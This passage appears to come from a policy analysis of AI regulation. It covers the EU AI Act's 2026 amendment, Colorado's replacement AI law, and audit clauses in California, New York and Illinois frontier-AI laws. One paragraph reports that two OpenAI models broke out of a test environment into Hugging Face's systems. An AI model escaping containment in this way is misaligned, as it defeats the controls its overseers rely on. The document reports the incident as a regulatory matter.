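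Warnock wanted one limit that applied to everybody and left nothing to argue about. Under the Council's plan, Parliament would set a 30-day maximum, and scientists would bargain with the HFEA over a limit for each project within that maximum. Researchers have only recently reached day 14, so the maximum would probably restrict very little at first, as was the case with the original limit. The project limits would matter more, and the public would find them harder to follow.

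## The EU AI Act: from the 2021 draft to the 2026 amendment

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act are much harder to check than a 14-day limit, because the EU wrote them in general terms and left the details to technical standards. The committees writing the standards missed two deadlines. On July 27, 2026, an amendment took effect that postponed the duties on many high-risk systems by 16 months. Those duties had been due to start six days later.

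The Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Company executives had asked in the same letter for a delay to both sets of duties, but the duties on general-purpose models began on time.

### Two sets of duties, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt a position, and their negotiators then agree on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues.

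The Commission's proposal of April 2021 banned a few uses of AI and set duties for high-risk systems. These were either safety components of products that EU law already regulated, such as toys, lifts and machinery, or systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and policing. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, would have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added one later, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

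| Stage | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Duties for every system on the list and for safety components of regulated products | No separate duties |
| Council, December 2022 | Exempts systems that play a purely accessory part in a decision | Extends high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, with details to follow |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Covers listed systems only if they pose a significant risk, and adds an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights | Separate duties for "foundation models," including risk management and a summary of copyrighted training data |
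| Final Act, 2024 | Exempts listed systems that do only minor tasks, if the provider documents and registers them | Documentation and copyright duties for nearly all, plus testing, incident reporting and security for the most capable |
| Amendment, 2026 | Later start, narrower scope | Duties unchanged |

The bargaining over high-risk systems was mostly about which ones to cover. Companies objected that the list would catch trivial software, such as a program that sorts job applications into folders, and both the Council and Parliament narrowed it. Under the final text, a provider can decide that its own system is exempt unless the system profiles people. A provider that does so must record its reasons and enter the system in a public database. In 2021, more than 100 civil society groups had asked for organizations that use high-risk AI to assess its effect on people's rights. The final Act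 requires this mainly of public bodies and of companies that provide public services.

How to regulate general-purpose models became the harder question after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Before the release, OpenAI had told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, in a paper that TIME published in June 2023. Parliament's June 2023 text took a similar view of such models but set separate duties for their providers. More than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus then signed an open letter arguing that Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness.

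In November 2023, with the negotiations almost finished, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed that companies follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with the American labs, had lobbied against the rules. Parliament refused to give up binding duties. After three days of talks, Parliament and the Council reached a deal on December 9, 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

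The final Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The three governments lost the argument over binding duties and penalties, but the compromise kept part of their idea by letting providers follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The Act delayed fines on model providers until August 2026, a year after the duties began.

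### How late standards gave opponents an opening

The Act does not say how accurate a high-risk system must be. EU product laws usually set general requirements and leave the figures and test methods to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume it complies unless they can show otherwise.

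Suppose a company sells a ride-on toy that uses AI to brake before it hits something. If a standard exists, the company can run the prescribed tests and be fairly sure that the toy is legal. Otherwise, it must decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and hope that a regulator agrees. It may also need an outside inspector. EU law lets makers of some products check their own work if they follow harmonised standards, but if the product contains high-risk AI, standards or substitutes written by the Commission must also cover all the AI Act's technical requirements.

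The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the Act, and wanted them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. National governments were also late. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had named the enforcement contact point that was due to the Commission by August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai.

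In July 2025, 46 chief executives and other leaders asked the European Commission for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). They included the heads of Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. Their letter, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, asked the EU to use the time for "further simplification of the new rules." A Commission spokesperson replied on July 4, "There is no stop the clock." On November 19, however, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

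Late standards made it possible to ask for a delay without opposing the Act's purpose, as US railroads had done with train control. They also weakened the case of people who would normally have opposed a delay, because it is hard to argue that a company should obey a rule when nobody can tell it what the rule requires. The start date was in the Act itself, so only an amendment could move it, and once an amendment was proposed, every other clause was open to bargaining.

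The 2024 Act let the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies failed to deliver, and companies could have relied on those instead of the standards. But by the time of the amendment, these specifications were late too.

Companies also help write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing the AI standards came from companies or consultancies. The rule's start therefore depended partly on people whose employers would benefit from a delay. This does not show that anyone slowed the work on purpose, and few people outside industry have the expertise or time to write standards.

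The Commission's proposal would have made this dependence worse. The duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on a final date if it never did. The Council and Parliament replaced this with fixed dates: December 2, 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The date for regulated products is 12 months later than in the 2024 Act.

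### The fight over machinery

Parliament approved its negotiating position on March 26, 2026, by 569 votes to 45. By then it agreed with the Council and the Commission on the delayed dates, according to Conventus Law, a legal publisher. The dispute was over AI in products that other EU laws already cover.

The 2024 Act lists EU product safety laws in two sections. Products covered by laws in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products covered by laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU writes similar requirements into those laws instead. Moving a law from Section A to Section B therefore takes its products out of most of the AI Act.

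VDMA, which represents German machine builders, wanted at least the machinery law moved to Section B. ZVEI, the electrical industry's association, made its case with the Commission's figures. Its *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026) put the extra cost of compliance at up to €319,000 for a single high-risk product, or €23,850 to €40,400 if the company could build on existing procedures. ZVEI thought the true costs were even higher. But the lower range is probably more accurate for an established machine builder, since machinery law already requires it to assess risks.

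Germany took up the demand when Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised at the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, to free industrial AI from the Act's restrictions, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). In February, ten governments had already pressed for changes to the deadlines and for clarity on the overlap with machinery law, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. They included France, Germany and Italy, which in 2023 had argued for regulating uses of AI but not the models.

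Parliament went further than the governments. Its center-right and conservative groups gained seats in the 2024 election, and the largest of them wanted lighter rules for every industrial sector. Arba Kokalari, Parliament's lead negotiator, said Parliament had tried to move 12 laws, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*.

Talks over this question collapsed on April 28 after 12 hours, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*. Without a deal, the original duties would have started on August 2 with no standards in place. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, said "Big Tech is probably popping champagne" while European companies that had prepared faced chaos. Few people on either side wanted that outcome, which put pressure on those holding out for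 more. VDMA claimed it would rather keep the 2024 text than accept a halfway solution. Machine builders could take that position because their own duties did not begin until August 2027.

Negotiators reached a deal on May 7 after nine more hours of talks. The Council accepted the move for machinery but refused it for the other 11 laws. Parliament adopted the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29.

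The machine builders' association VDMA had asked legislators to leave out wording on new health and safety requirements. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), nevertheless requires the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law by August 2, 2028, at a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. If the Commission finishes on time, the practical loss of protection may be small. If it is late, AI in machinery will face only the requirements already in the machinery law. The US chemicals law also had this weakness of depending on later rulemaking.

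For the other product laws, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing rules already give equivalent protection, and may then switch off the matching parts of the AI Act. Parliament or the Council can block such a decision.

### What the amendment added

The amendment also made the Act stricter by banning "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe links the ban to the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people had used to undress women in photographs. The outcry came while a bill with a firm deadline was passing through Parliament, and supporters of a ban added it to the bill, as lobbies do with their own demands when a bill must pass.

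The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers providers who sell a system for this purpose, and providers whose system lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably produce such images without much technical work. People and organizations that use an AI system break the rule only if they set out to make this material. The EU could introduce the ban within months because providers can tell what it prohibits without a harmonised standard, although regulators and companies will still argue over what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

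The second change concerns the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep several fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. For the systems in its charge, the AI Office can:

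- enter and search a company's premises in the EU;
- order access to a system and an explanation of how it works;
- make a company's promises legally binding;
- impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

Many large AI companies therefore answer to one regulator for these products instead of 27. This is simpler for them, but they can no longer deal mainly with the most lenient or least prepared national authority.

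### A pause or a rollback?

The Commission defends the new dates in its press release *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), arguing that standards and other support should be in place before the rules apply. The amendment's preamble gives the same reason and adds that national authorities were late.

The AI amendment is part of a much larger program. Since February 2025 the Commission has put forward ten "omnibus" packages to simplify laws on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Critics see the amendment as a retreat under pressure. Days before the Commission proposed it, 127 civil society groups and trade unions called the Commission's wider plans for digital law the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, by contrast, thinks the Act overregulates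 and the amendment hardly helps. She argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only given itself more time.

The case for some delay is good, because the standards missed two deadlines and starting the duties without standards would have favored large companies that can pay lawyers to interpret vague rules. The Commission refused a delay in July 2025 and later changed its position, but this does not prove that it gave in to lobbying, because the second deadline for standards passed in between.

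The amendment did more than a pause, which would have changed only the dates. Besides moving machinery, it made two changes unrelated to the late standards. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people. It also weakened companies' duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now need only take measures to support their learning.

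The delay also has a permanent effect. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly afterward. According to the preamble, a company that has sold one unit of a model by then can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements. Each month of delay therefore adds to the systems that may never have to comply, much as the US chemicals law of 1976 exempted substances already on sale. The AI Act's exemption is less generous, since AI products change more often than chemicals do, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

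Legislators rejected several proposed changes. The Commission had proposed that providers who exempt their own systems should no longer have to register them, but the Council and Parliament restored that duty with a shorter form. They also kept the strict test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. On balance, the EU had to amend the Act in 2026 because standards were late, and much of the rest of the amendment resulted from industry lobbying. The amendment weakened and delayed the high-risk duties but left most of their text intact.

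Whether the postponed duties survive now depends on what happens before December 2027. Unlike the US railroads' extension, the delay came with no interim targets, so AI companies don't have to act on these duties until the new dates. The amendment's preamble calls for the Commission to have support ready "in due time," but sets no penalty if it does not. Only one standard had been published by October 2026, so companies could well seek another delay next year on the same grounds.

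### Why the duties on general-purpose models held

In their July 2025 letter, the executives asked for the same pause on the duties for models. The US government was also hostile to the Act. The duties still began on schedule on August 2, 2025, and the 2026 amendment left them almost unchanged.

One reason is that the duties on models did not depend on harmonised standards. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code of practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about two months late but a few weeks before the duties began. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission has not requested standards for models. The disadvantage for companies is that following the code does not bring the presumption of conformity that a standard would.

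The duties also needed only one regulator to be ready, and they applied to few companies, most of them American. These companies lobbied, as the theory of concentrated costs predicts, but they had less political support in Europe than machine builders, which have factories, workers and national governments to speak for them. Mistral was an exception, and France had already used its influence for the company in 2023, when the compromise removed much of the burden on smaller models. By November 2025, when the Commission opened the Act to amendment, the duties had applied to model providers for three months and several had signed the code, so a delay would have saved them less.

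These duties have been tested only briefly, because the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

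The office had a reason to act at once, because in July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to Yicai. By October the handling of incidents at AI labs had become the rules' first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

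The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The amendment promises the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure," so the EU's budget negotiators will decide how many people it can hire.

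## The Colorado AI Act: repealed before it took effect

Colorado postponed its duties on high-risk AI almost a year before the EU did, and then repealed the most demanding of them. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader, sponsored both the 2024 law and its replacement. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office throughout, so a change in party control cannot explain the repeal.

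### The 2024 law and its model

Besides jobs, loans and housing, the 2024 law covered decisions about education, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services, if an AI system made the decision or was a substantial factor in it. The duty of reasonable care applied to both developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them. It concerned algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of race, age, disability or another protected trait.

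The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) also required deployers to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination. A company that did all this would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

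The draft came out of a bipartisan study group of legislators from nearly 30 states, which met seven times in 2023 to hear from AI experts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2024). Connecticut Senator James Maroney led the group and then coordinated his bill with Rodriguez's. Rodriguez's bill largely copied Maroney's and took some of its definitions from the EU AI Act, as Rodriguez explained on a law firm's podcast, Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026).

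Workday, an HR technology company, may also have influenced the text. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill originated in model legislation from the company. Workday said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado.

The first round of bargaining lasted 28 days. Rodriguez filed the bill on April 10, 2024, and the legislature passed it on May 8, by 41 votes to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. Before it passed, the sponsors removed a section on general-purpose AI models and dropped criminal justice and essential goods from the decisions it covered. The Connecticut bill that Colorado had copied failed after Connecticut's governor threatened a veto.

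### Two years of failed revisions

Governor Jared Polis signed the law on May 17, 2024. He objected that it would judge companies by a negligence standard instead of targeting intentional discrimination, according to Littler's *Colorado’s Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden* (2024). But he told reporters that he was comfortable signing because the start date, February 2026, left time for improvements. The legislature had delayed the start date partly to allow for them. California had done the same with its 2018 privacy law, which it amended before the law took effect.

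In June 2024 Polis, who had signed the law, Rodriguez, its lead sponsor, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only official who could enforce it, published a joint letter promising to revise the law before it took effect. They also said they were open to delaying it. A company that read the letter had little reason to start work on an impact assessment.

Rodriguez first tried to revise the law in spring 2025. His bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025). Technology companies still objected, and on May 5 he asked the committee to shelve the bill. A last-minute attempt to postpone the law also failed.

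Polis then added AI to the agenda of an August special session, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. Simon reports in *Colorado's AI Act* that more than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists for the six-day session. Rodriguez now proposed dropping the risk assessments as well as the duty of care, which would have left little except disclosure and a right to correct errors.

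Consumer groups, unions and some businesses reached a tentative deal on a Sunday evening, but it collapsed the next morning over liability. Late on Sunday, Rodriguez had introduced an amendment to make developers and deployers jointly liable, so that either could have had to pay the full damages regardless of its share of the blame. Technology leaders warned that AI developers would leave the state, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Rodriguez withdrew the amendment, but too late to save the deal. Legislators settled for delaying the law's start to June 30, 2026.

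The law outlasted four rival bills and a lobbying campaign only because its critics could not agree on what should replace it. Simon concluded from its survival that it was remarkably resilient, which was reasonable at the time.

### The lawsuit and the replacement

After the special session, civil society and technology groups agreed to negotiate through an outside facilitator, whom Polis hired. By January 2026 a task force was meeting for at least two hours a week. The talks included venture capitalists and other groups that Rodriguez said he had not consulted enough in 2024.

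The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 law on April 24, 2026, four months after an executive order had directed it to challenge state AI laws. On April 27 the court blocked enforcement while the case continued. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes this as a temporary restraining order, which doesn't decide whether a law is constitutional. A state's attorney general normally defends its laws in court, but Weiser had been asking for changes to this one for almost two years.

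Rodriguez and the Senate president, James Coleman, introduced the replacement on May 1. It enacted many of the task force's recommendations, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The Senate approved it 34 to 1 on May 7 and the House 57 to 6 on May 9. Business groups had complained that the legislature rushed the 2024 law through in four weeks, but the replacement passed in just over one week. The legislature's analysts marked their cost estimate as preliminary "due to time constraints," according to Armstrong and Vivek's *SB 26-189* (2026). Most of the bargaining had already taken place in the task force, so legislators had little time to examine the result.

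### The two laws compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the 2024 law, covers a system only if its output actually affects the outcome of a decision, whereas the 2024 law required only that the output could affect it.

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty, but existing anti-discrimination law applies |
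| Checking the system | Risk program and yearly impact assessment | Nothing |
| Reporting discrimination | To the attorney general within 90 days | Nothing |
| Developers' documents for deployers | Uses, training data, limits, and how the developer tested for bias | Uses, training data, limits, and instructions for human review |
| Notice before a decision | To each person directly, where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
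| Explanation after a refusal | The main reasons, the AI's role, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, the decision and the AI's role, with details of the data on request |
| Correcting data | Any incorrect personal data | Factual errors, but not scores, opinions or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person with power to overrule the system |
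| Chatbots | Must disclose that they are AI, unless it is obvious | Nothing |
| Detailed rules | The attorney general may write them | The attorney general must write rules on explanations and human review by January 1, 2027 |

The replacement law narrows or removes several exemptions. Under the 2024 law, banks complied automatically if their AI was subject to equally strict federal or state supervision, and this exemption is gone. Lenders can still use the notice that federal credit law requires if it contains the information the Colorado law requires. Insurers must now follow the law when they hire people. Companies doing certain work for the Defense Department or NASA have also lost an exemption.

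The 2024 law partly exempted small companies. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could generally skip the risk program, the impact assessments and a public statement on their website, but they still owed people reasonable care, notice, an explanation and an appeal. The 2026 law has no such exemption, but it also drops the duties that small deployers could skip.

The new law gives health care a broader exemption than the 2024 law, which exempted health providers only for low-risk recommendations that a clinician had to act on. It exempts most organizations covered by the federal health-privacy law, except in their hiring. These organizations must still tell patients in general terms that they use the technology the law regulates, and explain decisions about financial help.

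### Is the new law better?

The sponsors argue that under the new law people still learn what went into a decision and can correct mistakes, while companies escape an onerous regime. Their case is stronger than the word "repeal" suggests. A company can tell whether it has sent a notice within 30 days, but under the 2024 law it would have had to guess whether a court would find its care reasonable. The new law also requires human reviewers to consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output, while the 2024 law did not say what a reviewer had to do.

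The liability section may be the best part. Developers and deployers can both be liable under existing anti-discrimination law, and courts divide the fault according to each one's share. A contract cannot make either one cover liability for the other's discrimination, so a software vendor can't use its standard terms to pass all the risk to a small employer. This settled the dispute that wrecked the deal in August 2025.

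The new law does not require anyone to look for discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants with disabilities more often than others. Under the 2024 law, the employer would have had to analyze this risk every year and tell the attorney general if it found that the tool had discriminated. Under the 2026 law, a rejected applicant learns that software played a part and can ask for a human to look again, but cannot see a pattern across thousands of rejections. The employer may refuse the request if a review is not commercially reasonable, which a company with 10,000 applicants is likely to claim.

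The repealed assessment requirement might have achieved less than its supporters hoped. Companies would not have had to file the assessments, partly because the state lacked the staff to read them. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who appeared on the podcast with Rodriguez, said that companies commonly write two assessments, one public and one protected by attorney-client privilege. Scherer, who supported the 2024 law, called its enforcement provisions very weak.

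Enforcement looks weak under the new law as well. The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law applies for only half of that year, but this is still very little money for overseeing every large employer, lender and landlord in the state. However, the attorney general does not have to give companies 60 days to fix violations if they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

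Overall, the new law is weaker than the original act at preventing discrimination but somewhat better at helping people who already suspect it. Its main advantage is that it will probably take effect, which the original never did.

### Why the 2024 law fell

The law's unclear drafting caused serious problems. The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, said the definition of AI could describe all software. Rodriguez recalled a task force member who sold photographs for medical equipment and whose lawyer had told him that the law covered him because it mentioned health care. Banks worried about their fraud detection. But clearer definitions and a few exemptions would have solved these problems, and the attorney general could have written rules. Bad drafting therefore explains why the law needed amending, but not why the duty of care disappeared.

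Federal pressure came too late to explain those concessions either, since Rodriguez had offered to give up the duty in May 2025 and the risk assessments in August, eight months before the court order. The lawsuit probably changed the bargaining in the last weeks. Until the order on April 27, consumer groups could refuse a poor deal and let the old law take effect on June 30. Afterward they no longer had that option, which may help explain why so few legislators voted no.

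Industry opposition mattered more, but companies turned down two lighter versions of the law in 2025, either of which would have removed the duty of care. Holding out made sense because the governor also wanted changes, and each failed negotiation seemed likely to lead to another. Companies eventually got terms fairly close to what Rodriguez had offered in August, plus the liability rule they preferred.

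Governor Polis made it possible for the interest groups to wait. He signed a law he disliked, put it on the agenda of the special session and hired the facilitator. Coalitional drift describes this poorly, because the enacting coalition had never really agreed on the text. Polis's agreement had depended from the start on rewriting the law.

The law also had few defenders outside the legislature. It had not yet given anyone a notice, an explanation or an appeal, so the public had no protections they were used to and would miss. Rodriguez said that some companies were ready for the February date, but those companies do not seem to have fought for the law, and the rest could still avoid the whole cost of complying. Patashnik's account of policy feedback predicts that a law is weakest before it takes effect, and the 2024 law remained at that stage for two years, through two regular sessions and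 a special one.

The model's failure extended beyond Colorado. Connecticut, where the Colorado act's text came from, enacted an AI law on May 29, 2026, but that law sets targeted requirements for several uses of AI, according to *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026).

Colorado's new law has a much shorter wait. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, days before the legislature's next regular session, so opponents would have needed a special session to change it first. The attorney general's rules are due the same day. If they are late, companies can ask for more time, arguing that nobody has told them what a proper explanation looks like. European companies also asked for more time when the AI standards were late.

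## State laws on frontier AI and the federal attempt to override them

Colorado legislators dropped yearly impact assessments from the state's AI law and have not restored them. Independent audits, a similar check, have had more success. Legislators in California and New York cut them from their bills on the most powerful AI models, but Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, and a bill before Congress would require audits nationwide. As introduced, that bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements.

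All of these measures apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In an independent audit, an outside firm checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety plan.

### The audit clause in California's vetoed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and whose computing power cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

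In June 2024, after the California Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1, an Assembly committee added audits to the bill. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors. A later version would have required a yearly audit from January 2026 instead, but the audit would no longer have held up a release (California Legislature, *SB 1047*).

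The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The committee replied that the bill's risk assessments matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. His objection had little to do with audits, but a California governor can strike single items only from spending bills, so the veto also blocked the audit clause.

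### The expert group and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened experts as the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, in June 2025, drew on historical case studies, empirical research and modeling, and recommended that developers be more open about their safety work and that outsiders assess the risks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes the group's view that both are "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare."

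The group made it easier for Newsom to sign a second bill. Wiener could base the bill on advice that Newsom had asked for, so Newsom could not easily call it uninformed. The new bill, SB 53, dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models, the requirement that developers be able to shut models down, and the proposed state agency. It mainly required large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

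The group had less influence over audits. Successive versions of SB 53 show when legislators added them and roughly when they cut them:

- The version of July 8, 2025 made developers disclose how far they used outside assessors, but did not make them hire any.
- On July 16 the Assembly's privacy committee proposed yearly audits of whether developers complied with their own plans, according to the committee's *SB 53* (2025). They would have started in 2030, to give a very young auditing industry time to grow.
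- The version Newsom signed in September had no audits.

The clause lasted less than three months, even though it would have cost developers nothing for more than four years. The revenue threshold for a large developer also rose between July and September, from $100 million to $500 million.

It is unclear who asked for the audits to be removed. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups were "opposed unless amended," meaning they would drop their opposition in return for changes. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) attributes significant changes in the bill to pressure from AI developers. The 2030 start date may also have made the audit clause easier to trade away, because it would do little for its supporters until then.

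### New York's agreed changes

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. As introduced, it required large developers to hire outside auditors and report to the attorney general every year. In May 2025 a coalition wrote to legislators that mandatory reviews, "namely the annual independent audits," would slow innovation and hurt new companies most, according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The final law does not require audits. City & State New York's account of the final negotiations in December does not list the audits among the sponsors' losses, so legislators had probably removed them before they passed the bill in June.

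The December bargaining followed a procedure peculiar to New York. The legislature passes most bills by June, and the governor can take until the end of the year to act on them. Instead of vetoing a bill, the governor can sign it after legislative leaders agree in writing to amend it early the next year. These changes, called chapter amendments, let the governor rewrite a bill that both chambers have passed through private talks with a few legislators. The governor has this power because the legislature would almost certainly not override a veto.

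Governor Kathy Hochul opened the talks by proposing to replace the entire RAISE Act with a near copy of California's SB 53. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, refused, but after a stalemate they accepted her text as the base and won some additions. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, compared with 15 days in California. They must also describe their safety measures "in detail."

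The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing unsafe models. They also lost a definition of large developers based on computing costs, which would have covered companies that spend billions in venture capital but earn little. The maximum fines shrank to a tenth of their earlier size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

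Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like Governor Polis in Colorado, she signed a bill she did not like. But she settled the replacement text first, so the bargaining lasted a few months instead of the two years it took there. This weakened the law immediately but probably made the remaining provisions more likely to last.

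The amendments created an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. The office can adopt rules "as needed," a power that California's law doesn't give its agency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It can ask for more reports and publications, but it may not be able to require an audit that legislators left out. Gounardes has since introduced a bill in the New York State Senate to have outside verifiers check whether developers follow their plans. An Assembly bill with the same title is in committee.

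### How Illinois restored audits

Illinois copied most of its law, SB 315, from California and New York and then added audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its internal controls and its compliance with the law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the requirements. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must explain every departure from the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that fails to have the audit done can be fined $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

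*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the bill passed the House unanimously and that only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it regulates, supported it. TechNet objected to the bill's audits, which it said would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

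In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team explained the company's reasons to a Senate committee. She said OpenAI still thought the federal government was better placed to lead on frontier safety, but that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could in practice set a national direction. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market. Large developers already had to comply with two such laws, so a third that used the same definitions was better than one written from scratch.

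The audits were also cheap for these companies. They check whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety plan. A company that already follows its plan mostly pays for the auditor's time, a small expense for a business with revenue above $500 million. Supporting the bill may also have earned the companies goodwill, though neither has given that as a reason. The revenue threshold exempts most new competitors, which weakens the explanation Stigler's theory would suggest, that the companies wanted to burden them.

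Trade groups had different interests, since many of their members train no frontier models and would gain nothing from a uniform rule for companies that do. The bill mattered to them mainly as a precedent, because a state that requires audits of frontier developers might later require them of other companies. TechNet's objection was still reasonable. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but few exist for AI safety, and the EU's difficulties show how long such standards take to write.

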